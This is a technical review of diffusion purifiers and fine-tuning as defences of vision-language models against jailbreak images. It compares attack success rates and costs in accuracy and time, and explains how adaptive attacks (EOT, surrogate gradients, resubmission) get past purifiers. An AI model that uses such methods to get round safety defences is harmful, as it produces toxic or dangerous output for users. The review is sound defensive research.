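Wang and colleagues argue that light purification turns the perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, which the model then handles badly. To show this, they subtracted the original photograph from the purified one and examined the distribution of what remained. Their main measure was kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and lower for a flat distribution. The raw perturbations had a kurtosis of 1.6 to 1.8, because the optimisation pushes many values towards the limit. After 50 steps of DiffPure, the remainder had a kurtosis of 2.7 to 3.8.

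Applying DiffPure to a photograph with added noise of 30/255 and no attack didn't improve the success rate (44.1% before, 44.3% after). This is consistent with the noise schedule. A denoiser that starts 50 steps in is set to remove noise of about 0.17, but the added noise brings the total to about 0.29, so some of the excess remains.

The toxicity that remains after purification also looks like the general increase that noise causes. At 64/255, the attack raised the share of answers with hateful remarks about groups, the content it was optimised for, from 2.7% to 15.9%, and 50 steps of DiffPure brought it down to 2.9%. The same purification reduced profanity only from 49.6% to 32.2%, compared with 25.1% for a clean picture. Gaussian noise alone gives almost the same rates, with 3.6% of answers hateful and 31.2% profane.

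The sizes fit less well. After 50 steps, the remainder of the 16/255 attack had a standard deviation of about 7 on the 0-to-255 scale, yet the success rate was 45.0%, compared with 38.5% for random noise twice that size. A histogram doesn't show how pixels are arranged, so a bell-shaped remainder may still contain a coordinated pattern. After comparing embeddings in their supplement, Wang and colleagues similarly concede that small step counts leave adversarial information in the image.

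The purifier may also do some of the damage itself. The ImageNet model accepts only 256-by-256 pictures, so the pipeline must resize each image before and after purification, and Wang and colleagues warn that this may introduce artefacts. Four very different inputs (the noisy photograph and the three attacks) all had rates between 44.3% and 45.5% after the 50-step purifier, as one would expect if the purifier determined the rate. Purifying the untouched photograph would test this, but the published results for the unmodified MiniGPT-4 don't include that run.

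### Teaching the model to tolerate noise

If purified images still contain noise, developers can train the model to ignore it. DiffPure-VLM purifies images with DiffPure, then passes them to a VLM fine-tuned for this purpose on the Robust-VLGuard dataset.

The dataset has 2,000 safety examples. Half come from VLGuard, and in these the picture is part of the harmful request. The other half are text-only safety instructions. Wang and colleagues paired 500 of these with random photographs, because a jailbreak picture usually has nothing to do with the request either. The dataset also includes 4,467 ordinary examples (charts, arithmetic, general questions, long answers) to keep the model useful. During training, 70% of the pictures receive Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15 of the pixel range. The training adjusts the image encoder through a small set of added weights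 and, for MiniGPT-4, also adjusts the connecting layer. It takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

In the table, the toxicity columns give the attack success rate in percent, and the attack has a budget of 32/255.

| Model | MM-Vet, clean picture | MM-Vet, noisy picture | Toxic, clean picture | Toxic, attacked | Toxic, attacked then purified (50 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, original | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 65.0 | 53.1 |
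| InternVL2, tuned | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7 | 66.0 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, tuned | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, original | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 59.4 | 45.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, tuned | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

With 150 steps the tuned models did slightly better still, at 32.8%, 42.5% and 11.9%.

Fine-tuning alone gives almost no protection against the attack. The tuned InternVL2 was more toxic under attack than the original, and the other two models improved by only 4 to 6 points. Tolerance of random noise evidently doesn't carry over to optimised perturbations. The tuning lowers the model's baseline toxicity, and the purifier then returns the model to that level. Most of the gain from the full pipeline therefore comes from the safety examples, which would help with any image.

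The table also weakens the case that purifiers need a noise-tolerant model. DiffPure already brought the rate to within 3 points of the baseline on the original InternVL2 and within 1 point on the original LLaVA-1.5. A large gap, about 11 points, remained only on MiniGPT-4, which was also the only model where tuning closed the gap. The explanation that DiffPure turns perturbations into harmful noise therefore fits only one of the three models.

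The noisy training images may still have helped. Wang and colleagues also tuned each model on VLGuard, with a different mix of examples and apparently no added noise. After purification, the rate for the VLGuard version of InternVL2 was 8 points above the baseline, compared with 3.5 for the Robust-VLGuard version. The VLGuard version was also much less useful than the original model, scoring 42.9 on MM-Vet compared with 59.9. The paper reports this as a drop of 7.0, but its own scores differ by 17.0. All the MM-Vet scores come from models without a purifier, so they measure only the effect of the tuning.

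Fifty steps were not enough to bring InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4 back to the baseline against a 64/255 attack, and Wang and colleagues recommend 100 as the general setting.

### What a toxicity score misses

The tests so far measure rude or hateful language, which is only part of what jailbreaks are used to produce. The prompts are sentence openings for the model to continue, and few ask for anything dangerous. Perspective rates tone, so a calm, accurate guide to arson would probably score low, while a harmless answer containing a swear word may pass 0.5 on profanity and count as a successful attack. Counting such harmless answers as successes is partly why the baselines are so high.

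Qi and colleagues also scored the same answers with a second classifier, Detoxify, which put MiniGPT-4's baseline at 29.1%, compared with 34.8% from Perspective. They warn that such tools have limited accuracy and are inconsistent with one another. Both classifiers ranked the purifier settings in much the same order, so comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

A purifier could score well here and still let a model explain how to make a weapon. Testing for this requires sending the model harmful requests and checking whether it complies. The JPEG tests on jailbreak images did this with an automatic safety judge. The evidence for diffusion purifiers is much more limited and comes from two sources.

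### Counting answered requests

Fu and colleagues ran one small test of DiffCAP, their purifier that sets the noise level for each image. They used the panda attack at 16/255 on MiniGPT-4, with 40 harmful requests. The model answered 16 of them when shown a clean picture, 24 when shown the attacked picture and 14 after purification. The largest change was in the 13 requests about crime, where the model answered 6 with the clean picture, 12 with the attacked picture and 5 after purification.

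The attack row contains an error, because its four categories add up to 27 but the stated total is 24. The purified result is clearly below either number, but the two-request difference between the purified and clean pictures is not meaningful. Fu and colleagues say that benchmarking against jailbreaks is outside the scope of their paper.

The second source, *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), presents a defence with three parts. DiffPure's diffusion model processes the image, a language model (GPT-4o or the open Llama 3 8B) rewrites the user's text without changing its meaning, and a small language model, GPT-2, adds a short suffix to the rewritten text. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a judge found the VLM's answer harmless.

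The full BlueSuffix defence reduced the success rate to 0% for four of the five attacks in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison. The table shows their results for DiffPure alone. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful, first without a defence and then with DiffPure.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda attack | Image | 57.5 → 42.5 | 47.5 → 40.0 | 42.5 → 37.5 |
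| ImgJP | Image | 75.0 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 41.0 | 45.0 → 32.0 |
| GCG | Text | 60.0 → 59.0 | 46.0 → 44.0 | 58.0 → 58.0 |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0 → 80.0 | 59.0 → 58.0 | 60.0 → 61.0 |
| BAP | Both | 61.0 → 32.5 | 62.3 → 22.8 | 58.5 → 25.3 |

GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, AutoDAN searches for persuasive wording, and BAP combines rewritten text with a single image perturbation used for all requests. As expected, DiffPure does not counter GCG or AutoDAN, because it does not change the text.

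The reductions against the image attacks look disappointing, but the table has no clean-image baseline, so a high rate need not mean a weak purifier. As a rough check, DiffPure left the rate for the panda attack on MiniGPT-4 at 40.0%, and Fu and colleagues' model answered 16 of 40 harmful requests, also 40%, with a clean picture. The two groups judged answers separately, so the match may be luck, but it suggests that little of the attack's effect remained after DiffPure.

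The text parts do something different in kind. They make the model refuse requests that it would have answered with any picture, which is how the full system gets to 0%. To see how the parts add up, Zhao and colleagues switched them on and off under the BAP attack:

| Parts switched on | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Image purifier | 32.5 | 22.8 |
| Text rewriting | 22.4 | 18.2 |
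| Suffix | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Text rewriting and image purifier | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Suffix and image purifier | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Text rewriting and suffix | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| All three | 4.7 | 9.4 |

Either text part alone beats the image purifier alone, even though this attack depends partly on the image. Adding the image purifier to one text part gains only 2 to 4 points. Adding it to both gains 11 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 5 on MiniGPT-4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the purifiers help train the suffix model by weakening the attacks it learns from. They trained it on LLaVA's answers, which may be why LLaVA gains more. They found that rewriting the text without adding the suffix sometimes produced a stronger jailbreak than the user's original text.

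For a developer concerned only with harmful answers, text-side defenses are the better place to start. An image purifier is worth adding, but it doesn't provide most of the protection.

### Written instructions and openly harmful pictures

None of these four studies tested purification on images that spell out a forbidden request, as FigStep's do, or on images whose subject is itself dangerous. It probably wouldn't help, because a good purifier preserves such content. Fine-tuning is more promising, since half of Robust-VLGuard's safety examples pair a harmful picture with a matching request. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test their tuned models on FigStep, and they criticise VLGuard's evaluation for using only FigStep.

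### Do image jailbreaks work on other models?

All the attacks described above on open models used the target model's own weights. Companies that keep their weights private are exposed to these attacks only if an image made on one model also works on another.

Qi and colleagues found that jailbreak images transferred, to a degree, among three open models. An image made on InstructBLIP raised MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate from 34.8% to 52.4%, and one made on LLaVA raised it to 44.8%. But they report the strongest of four images for each pair of models, and Gaussian noise alone raises MiniGPT-4's rate to 44.1%, so the increase from the LLaVA image might only reflect a degraded picture. The 52.4% is harder to explain that way, but InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same language model, Vicuna.

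*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) is a much larger study, covering more than 40 VLMs with different encoders, language models and training data. It looked for a single image that would jailbreak many models and found no broad transfer. Images transferred partly between models that started from identical weights and differed only in how much data they had seen or how long they had trained. They did not transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two, where developers usually fit the connecting network first and the language model afterwards. The results suggest that how image features enter the language model matters a great deal. The paper also suggests that an image may have too many adjustable values, so that the optimisation settles on a solution that works for only one model.

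Attacks that make a model misread an image transfer between models more easily than jailbreaks do. Fu and colleagues used two attacks to make MiniGPT-4 describe a false scene, and one of them was computed on CLIP encoders alone, without access to MiniGPT-4. Such an attack only has to move the image's embedding, and different encoders tend to represent a picture's content similarly. A jailbreak has to steer the language model behind the encoder, which is probably why it is more specific to one model.

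One later result points the other way. Zhao and colleagues sent BAP images made on open models to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, and got harmful answers in about 41% of cases. DiffPure alone cut this to between 1.4% and 2.7%, so the images contributed to the attack. Strangely, though, images made on three different open models gave nearly identical rates (41.0%, 41.1% and 40.7%), as if the source model hardly mattered. A system prompt telling Gemini to reject harmful requests worked as well as DiffPure. Sending the rewritten text with a randomly noisy image would show whether optimising the image contributed anything.

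Who benefits from a purifier against jailbreaks depends on how well image jailbreaks transfer between models. Qi and colleagues point out that a purifier does nothing for open models that people run themselves, because a user who wants harmful output can leave it out. For a closed model, a purifier is useful only to the extent that jailbreaks made on other models work on it, and most of the evidence suggests they transfer poorly. The clearest case for a purifier is a company that runs an open model as an online service. Attackers can download the same weights and compute gradients, but every image they send still has to go through the company's purifier.

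## What does purification cost in accuracy and time on ordinary images?

Most images sent to an online service are not adversarial, but a purifier alters and delays all of them. Diffusion purifiers lower LLaVA-1.5's performance slightly when it describes a scene, but a lot when it has to read text. They add a second or two per photograph, and minutes for a large image if the denoiser takes many steps.

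### Accuracy on unattacked images

Fu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 unattacked images per task. The caption columns give CIDEr scores, and the question columns give accuracy in percent. The budgets next to FARE and TeCoA, the two adversarially trained encoders, are those used to train them.

| Defence | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
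| None | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 34.6 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 36.1 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 28.3 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 20.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 61.6 | 68.3 | 27.6 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 24.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 48.6 | 63.2 | 20.7 |

Diffusion purification lowers scores more on tasks that need more detail. With DiffPure, LLaVA lost 44% of its accuracy on TextVQA's reading questions, but only 10% on VQAv2's general questions and 8% of its COCO caption score. With DiffCAP, it lost 24% on TextVQA and 6% on VQAv2. CLIP's accuracy at naming the object in Caltech101 pictures barely changed. It was 83.3% without a purifier, 83.6% with DiffPure and 82.6% with DiffCAP.

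Purification easily damages small text because each letter covers so few pixels. A dog may fill thousands of pixels, and enough of them still look like a dog after the purifier has added noise. On a distant sign, the difference between an E and an F may be a bar three pixels long. If that bar differs from its background by 30 on the 0-to-255 scale, DiffPure's noise level of 0.075 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 33 relative to the picture. Even an ideal reader who knew exactly where to look would then confuse the two letters about 8% of the time. When the noise hides the bar, the denoiser may fill in a plausible stroke that belongs to a different letter. At a level of 0.020, the noise is about 10 and the confusion practically disappears. Many purifiers also shrink the image to the diffusion model's fixed size, which damages small text further.

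JPEG-DL lowered accuracy on TextVQA by only 2.5 points. Legible lettering contrasts strongly with its background, so it produces large coefficients that survive rounding. On VQAv2, JPEG-DL lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, 1.5 more than DiffCAP, but a difference that small is weak evidence with 500 images. JPEG-DL's quantization steps are trained, so these figures may not apply to ordinary JPEG. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on clean shopping pages by 1.0 point at quality 95, 4.0 at quality 75 and 7.5 at quality 10. The margins of error are several points wide, and the task was to recognise product photos, so the test is weak evidence of how JPEG affects reading.

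The minimum noise level that DiffCAP needs against attack budgets above 4/255 seems to increase its performance loss on clean images. In a separate test for a budget of 8/255, with 100 images per dataset, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's accuracy on unattacked TextVQA images from 36.9% to 25.1%, a loss of 11.8 points compared with 8.8 in the main test. The COCO caption score fell from 125.9 to 122.2, whereas it rose in the main test. Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 3.3 for the separate test, but that average combines caption scores and accuracies across two models and four datasets, which obscures the loss on TextVQA.

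Purifying images with DiffCAP didn't lower LLaVA's scores on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there by asking yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number out of 100, rose for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B from 82.7 to 83.2 on the hardest of three question sets, from 84.3 to 85.1 on the middle one and from 85.0 to 86.3 on the easiest. Fu and colleagues suggest that the purifier suppresses misleading fine detail. The gains are small and come without margins of error, so it is safer to conclude only that DiffCAP did no harm here.

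### Alternatives that cost less

Adversarially trained encoders add no delay, because the developer only replaces the encoder's weights. FARE trained at 2/255 beat both diffusion purifiers on clean TextVQA and VQAv2 questions, though DiffCAP beat it on captions. Training at 4/255 gives more robustness to stronger attacks, but it lowered FARE's TextVQA score to 27.6%, about the same as DiffCAP's. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, LLaVA reads text as badly as it does when DiffPure purifies its images. A developer whose users mostly send documents and signs therefore has no reason, on clean accuracy alone, to prefer a diffusion purifier to FARE. The purifiers' advantage is that they keep LLaVA far more accurate on attacked images, at least against grey-box attackers.

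CLIPure leaves scores on clean images almost unchanged, but it barely protects captions. DiffPure-VLM requires fine-tuning the VLM to tolerate noise, which can make it somewhat less helpful.

A denoiser trained on attacked images may preserve more of the picture. Zhu and colleagues had three VLMs caption unattacked images and scored the captions with CLIP. DiffPure lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 95.1 to 79.5, while CoDefend's purifier lowered it only to 91.0. DiffPure lowered BLIP's score by 10% and BLIP-2's by 15%, compared with 4% and 6% for CoDefend's purifier. CoDefend's denoiser receives the incoming image without added noise, so it can still use the fine detail. DiffPure's high ImageNet noise level probably exaggerates the gap here too.

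### How much the picture changes

Two measures describe how far a purified picture is from the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the typical error in pixel values in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}} .$$

RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values. LPIPS compares a pretrained image network's responses to the two pictures, and it matches people's judgments of similarity better than RMSE does. LPIPS is 0 for identical pictures, and lower is better.

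On COCO photographs attacked through LLaVA, Fu and colleagues measured a PSNR of 25.4 decibels for DiffPure and 29.8 for DiffCAP, or typical errors of about 14 and 8 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. LPIPS was 0.304 for DiffPure and 0.200 for DiffCAP. They tested only images attacked at 4/255. Unattacked images would probably score about the same, because the perturbation can't contribute a typical error above 4 and the purifiers therefore cause most of the error.

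Measured by PSNR and LPIPS, the purified picture is further from the original than the attacked one was. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after purification. An 8/255 attack gave a PSNR of 34.2, a typical error of about 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. After DiffPure, the PSNR was 24.1, a typical error of about 16, and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, had risen from 0.155 to 0.262. Although the error is larger after purification, it usually doesn't mislead the model.

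According to Fu and colleagues, purifying too little leaves part of the attack in place, while purifying too much leaves visible artefacts. In DiffCAP, the balance depends on the similarity threshold and the size of each noise step. Large steps with a strict threshold add more noise than necessary, and small steps with a loose threshold stop the process too soon. With the threshold at 0.96, step sizes between 0.005 and 0.015 all gave better results than DiffPure.

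DiffCAP adds noise even to unattacked images, which need none, because its stopping rule depends on whether the embedding has settled, not on whether anyone has tampered with the image.

### Why diffusion takes seconds

Almost all of a diffusion purifier's time goes into denoising, because each step is a full run of a large neural network. In DiffCAP, each round of the search for a noise level takes about 4 milliseconds to add noise and 6 to compute the embedding. The whole purification takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Fu and colleagues attribute the speedup to DiffCAP's lower noise levels, which need about two thirds fewer denoising steps.

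These times are for COCO photographs processed one at a time. The main experiments ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The times exclude the VLM's own processing, so purification adds the full amount to the user's wait.

| Defence | Added time per image | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| FARE or TeCoA | none | none |
| JPEG-DL | 0.01 s | none (runs on an ordinary processor) |
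| CLIPure | 0.01 s | 0.3 GB |
| DiffCAP | 1.1 s | 2.5 GB |
| DiffPure | 2.3 s | 2.7 GB |

DiffCAP takes about 110 times as long as JPEG-DL, and DiffPure takes about 230 times as long. DiffCAP and DiffPure use similar amounts of memory because both load the same kind of denoising network, and running the network fewer times doesn't make it smaller. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that CoDefend, which runs a diffusion model and a language model, adds a non-negligible delay, but they give no times.

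Larger images take much longer to purify. Lin and colleagues ran the Divide-and-Conquer purifier on 960-by-540-pixel web pages, cutting each page into overlapping 256-pixel tiles that all had to go through the denoiser. With the purifier's official 200 denoising steps, one page took 45.6 seconds on an Nvidia H100, which is newer and faster than the A100. One photograph from TextVQA took 63.7 seconds.

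### Taking fewer steps

A purifier can save most of this time by taking larger steps. A common method, DDIM, first predicts the noise $\hat z$ in the current image $x(t)$ and uses it to estimate the clean image. It then jumps straight to a lower noise level $s$:

$$\hat x=\frac{x(t)-\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\hat z}{\sqrt{\alpha(t)}},\qquad x(s)=\sqrt{\alpha(s)}\;\hat x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(s)}\;\hat z .$$

Because the jump reuses the predicted noise instead of drawing fresh noise, the image stays close to one smooth path and can skip many intermediate noise levels. Lin and colleagues replaced the 200 steps with four, at noise levels of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The time fell from 45.6 to 1.05 seconds per web page and from 63.7 to 1.41 seconds per TextVQA photograph. Both versions lowered accuracy on clean web pages by 3.0 points, and their accuracies on TextVQA were within a point of each other.

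Lin and colleagues also shortened DiffCAP's denoising to two steps. CLIP's accuracy on clean and attacked images from Caltech101 and ImageNet-R stayed within 1.3 points of its accuracy with the published version. Most of the denoising steps therefore seem unnecessary, at least for recognising objects.

### Taking a single step

The purifier of Lei and colleagues, called OSCP, runs the denoiser once. It builds on consistency distillation, which trains a network $g$ to give the same clean result from every point on a denoising path:

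$$g(u_t,\,t)=g(u_{t'},\,t')\quad\text{for any two noise levels } t \text{ and } t' .$$

Here $u_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, compressed by the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5. During training, the original diffusion model moves a noisy image a short way along its denoising path, and the network learns to give the same output before and after the move. Once the outputs match along the whole path, one run of the network replaces many denoising steps.

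Lei and colleagues added perturbations that fool ResNet-50 to the random noise used in training, so that the network would learn to remove both. They also added an edge detector that draws the outlines of the incoming image during purification, and a second network that uses these outlines to keep the result close to the original.

They report the following times per image, all on one type of graphics processor:

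| Image size | DiffPure, noise level 0.10 | DiffPure, noise level 0.25 | OSCP, any noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 by 256 | 10 s | 24 s | 0.05 s |
| 512 by 512 | 27 s | 70 s | 0.1 s |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 145 s | 360 s | 0.5 s |

Lei and colleagues describe OSCP as a hundred times faster than earlier purifiers, but they compare it with a version of DiffPure that takes every small step. The gain over a well-tuned few-step purifier is probably much smaller, since the four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer was already 43 times faster than the 200-step original. Times from different studies aren't directly comparable, because DiffPure took 2.3 seconds on Fu and colleagues' hardware at a noise level of 0.075 and takes 10 seconds in this table at 0.10.

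OSCP lost less clean accuracy than DiffPure. ResNet-50 labelled 80.6% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly without purification, 77.6% after OSCP and 75.8% after DiffPure. In a test on 500 images, accuracy was only 75.0% with a plain one-step model, so the single step alone doesn't explain OSCP's lead. Accuracy was 77.0% with edge outlines added, and 76.8% with both the outlines and adversarial training. The outlines seem to recover about two points, or ten images, and the adversarial training adds nothing on clean images.

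OSCP saves time, but the noise it adds still damages images. It takes as long at a noise level of 0.25 as at 0.02. In another test on 500 images, its clean accuracy was about 81% at levels up to 0.10, 79.2% at 0.20 and 76.6% at 0.25. At level 0.25, its PSNR on attacked photographs was 24.13, practically the same as DiffPure's 24.11, though its LPIPS was slightly better.

Lei and colleagues tested OSCP on image classifiers and face recognition, not on VLMs. Purification would probably most affect a VLM's ability to read text. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder represents each 8-by-8 block of pixels, 192 colour values, with only four numbers, so small lettering may be distorted before the purifier adds any noise. The edge outlines could preserve larger letters, but nobody has measured whether a VLM can still read them.

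### One picture, several answers

Diffusion purifiers are random, so a VLM may give different answers to the same picture. A user who uploads a blurry receipt twice could get two different totals. JPEG and adversarially trained encoders are deterministic, so they don't have this problem.

A developer can purify the image several times, let the VLM answer about each copy, and return the most common answer. If each run reads a word correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five runs is right about 94% of the time. Voting helps only when the errors differ from run to run, so it won't correct the mistake if the noise wipes out the lettering every time or the VLM keeps misreading it in the same way. Voting also works only for answers that can match, such as a price or a product number, because two good captions rarely use the same words.

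Lin and colleagues found that four-step purification lowered Qwen3-VL's TextVQA score by 10.8 points on average with a single run, but by only 4.0 when the model voted over 20 runs. Those 20 runs take about 28 seconds of purification per photograph on one H100, and the VLM also has to answer 20 times. With the 200-step version, even four runs on a web page take about three minutes. A developer can shorten the wait by spreading the runs over several processors, but the total computation stays the same.

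Lei and colleagues call the network in OSCP deterministic. The single denoising run is deterministic, but the purifier draws random noise beforehand. They fixed the random seed in every experiment, so their scores don't show how much the results vary between draws. A developer could also fix the seed in a live service so that the same picture always gets the same answer, but an attacker who learned the seed would no longer have to allow for randomness.

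## What happened when attackers optimised through the purifiers of image classifiers?

In 2022, DiffPure's developers reported that it kept about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about the purifier. By the end of 2023, two other groups had brought that figure down to about 46%. A later group measured 17% or 39%, depending on how it counted successful attacks. The figures fell because the attacks and the counting rules changed, while DiffPure stayed the same. These results all come from attacks that make image classifiers assign wrong labels, so they don't measure protection against jailbreaks.

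### Why the gradient is hard to compute

An adaptive attacker who uses PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels. That gradient has to pass back through the classifier and then through every denoising step. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the image at some step. By the chain rule, passing it back through one step of DiffPure's update gives

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\Delta\,\big[g+2\,J(x,t)^{\top}g\big],$$

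where $J$ holds the derivatives of the denoising network's output with respect to its input. The fresh noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. At a noise level of 0.1, the attacker has to repeat this 100 times.

Memory is the first limit on backpropagating through the purifier. At each denoising step, $J$ depends on the image and the network's internal values, which ordinary backpropagation stores for every step. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory.

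The gradient can also vanish or explode. Kang, Song and Li (2023) point out in *DiffAttack* that each step runs a network with tens of layers, so the full chain has thousands. Multiplying the gradient by 1.05 at every step would make it 131 times as large after 100 steps, while multiplying it by 0.95 would leave less than 1% of it.

Finally, each run of the purifier draws different noise and therefore gives a different gradient. EOT deals with this by averaging over $N$ runs:

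$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(P(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(P_n(x)),y\big).$$

Each $P_n$ is one run with its own noise, and is an ordinary differentiable function once that noise is fixed. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and a single run gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 20 runs lowers that to 19%, and 128 runs to about 1%. Averaging $N$ runs requires $N$ purifications, forwards and backwards, for every step of the attack.

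Many early evaluations avoided these problems by using BPDA and treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This works well for JPEG, which preserves most of an image's structure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation gives the attack poor directions. Lee and Kim measured 81.5% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA and 46.8% when the gradient passed through a purifier.

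### The adjoint method and DiffPure's headline results

The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method to get the full gradient without storing the intermediate images. After purification, the evaluator runs the process backward from the purified image to the noisy one, replaying the same random noise. It recomputes each intermediate image and updates the gradient as it goes, so memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps.

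The method is exact in theory, but a numerical solver has to reconstruct the images. If the solver makes any error, the evaluator computes the gradient for slightly different images from those the purifier produced. The developers noted that the result matches the true gradient only if this error is small.

They combined this gradient with EOT and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and tested 512 random images per dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10, a common classifier, and 71.3% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. It beat the best adversarially trained classifiers that used no extra data by about five points. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept between 40.9% and 44.4% with three classifiers, a lead of three to eight points.

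DiffPure also seemed to handle more kinds of attack. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy against those but only 4.8% against an attack that shifts pixels, while DiffPure kept 70.0% and 55.0%. The drop to 4.8% shows a real weakness of adversarial training, but DiffPure's accuracies were measured with the same adjoint gradients.

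### What better gradients changed

Lee and Kim suspected that the adjoint method's solver was producing inaccurate gradients, so they replaced the method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps. The surrogate is small enough to differentiate directly, so the evaluator uses it to compute gradients and then tests the resulting image on the real purifier.

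On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD with EOT left DiffPure with 74.4% robust accuracy when it used nominally exact adjoint gradients, and 46.8% when it used gradients from a simplified surrogate of the purifier. AutoAttack with the surrogate gradients was weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 63.6%. AutoAttack became the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, which are deterministic, but Lee and Kim recommend against relying on it for purifiers.

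The results for GDMP show how a weak test can make a bad design look good. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that steers the denoising towards the incoming image. This steering, called guidance, preserves more of the picture.

| GDMP's guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Pixel distance | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
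| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance brings back the perturbation along with the image's content. This is evident under the stronger attack but not under BPDA, where guidance raises clean accuracy and hardly changes robust accuracy.

Kang and colleagues computed the gradient through the real purifier instead. They stored only the image at each step. During backpropagation, they recomputed one step at a time and discarded that computation before moving to the next. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. To counter vanishing gradients, they added a second term to the loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising process. This term acts at many points along the chain, so part of the gradient has a shorter path back to the pixels.

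DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 70.6% to 46.9% with the smaller classifier and from 71.3% to 45.3% with the larger one. At 4/255 the drops were smaller, to 71.9% and 75.0%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points. Two different methods had now given DiffPure an accuracy of about 47% with the same classifier, so neither result was likely to be a fluke.

The weaker tests had probably also led developers to choose the wrong noise level. DiffPure uses 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at this budget. In Lee and Kim's tests, robust accuracy rose with the noise level until 0.2, reaching 50.4%, compared with 44.8% at 0.1. The extra noise lowered clean accuracy, so the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is worse than DiffPure's developers thought.

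### One purification or many

Until then, most evaluators had purified the finished adversarial image once and checked the label. This is a noisy test when the purifier is random. If an image fools the classifier in 10% of runs, the defence will usually pass a single check, but an attacker who submits the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65%.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised this problem of resubmission in *DiffHammer*. They also argued that EOT can mislead an attack, because it averages gradients from runs that the attacker can exploit with those from runs that resist attack. Their attack concentrates on the exploitable runs.

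In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) accepted the point about resubmission but disputed the one about EOT. They blamed faulty gradients and found mistakes in all the earlier code that recomputed steps to save memory. Some evaluations averaged too few runs. Others probably recomputed steps at slightly different times from the originals because a common software library rounds its time values. None of them computed the gradient through guidance.

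After correcting these errors, Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with the larger classifier on 256 CIFAR-10 images. They counted an image as a failure if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. Under this rule, an ordinary attack left 36.9% robust accuracy with DiffHammer's gradient code and 17.2% with corrected gradients. DiffHammer's selective attack beat the ordinary one by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure with the majority vote described below, and did clearly worse than the ordinary one on GDMP.

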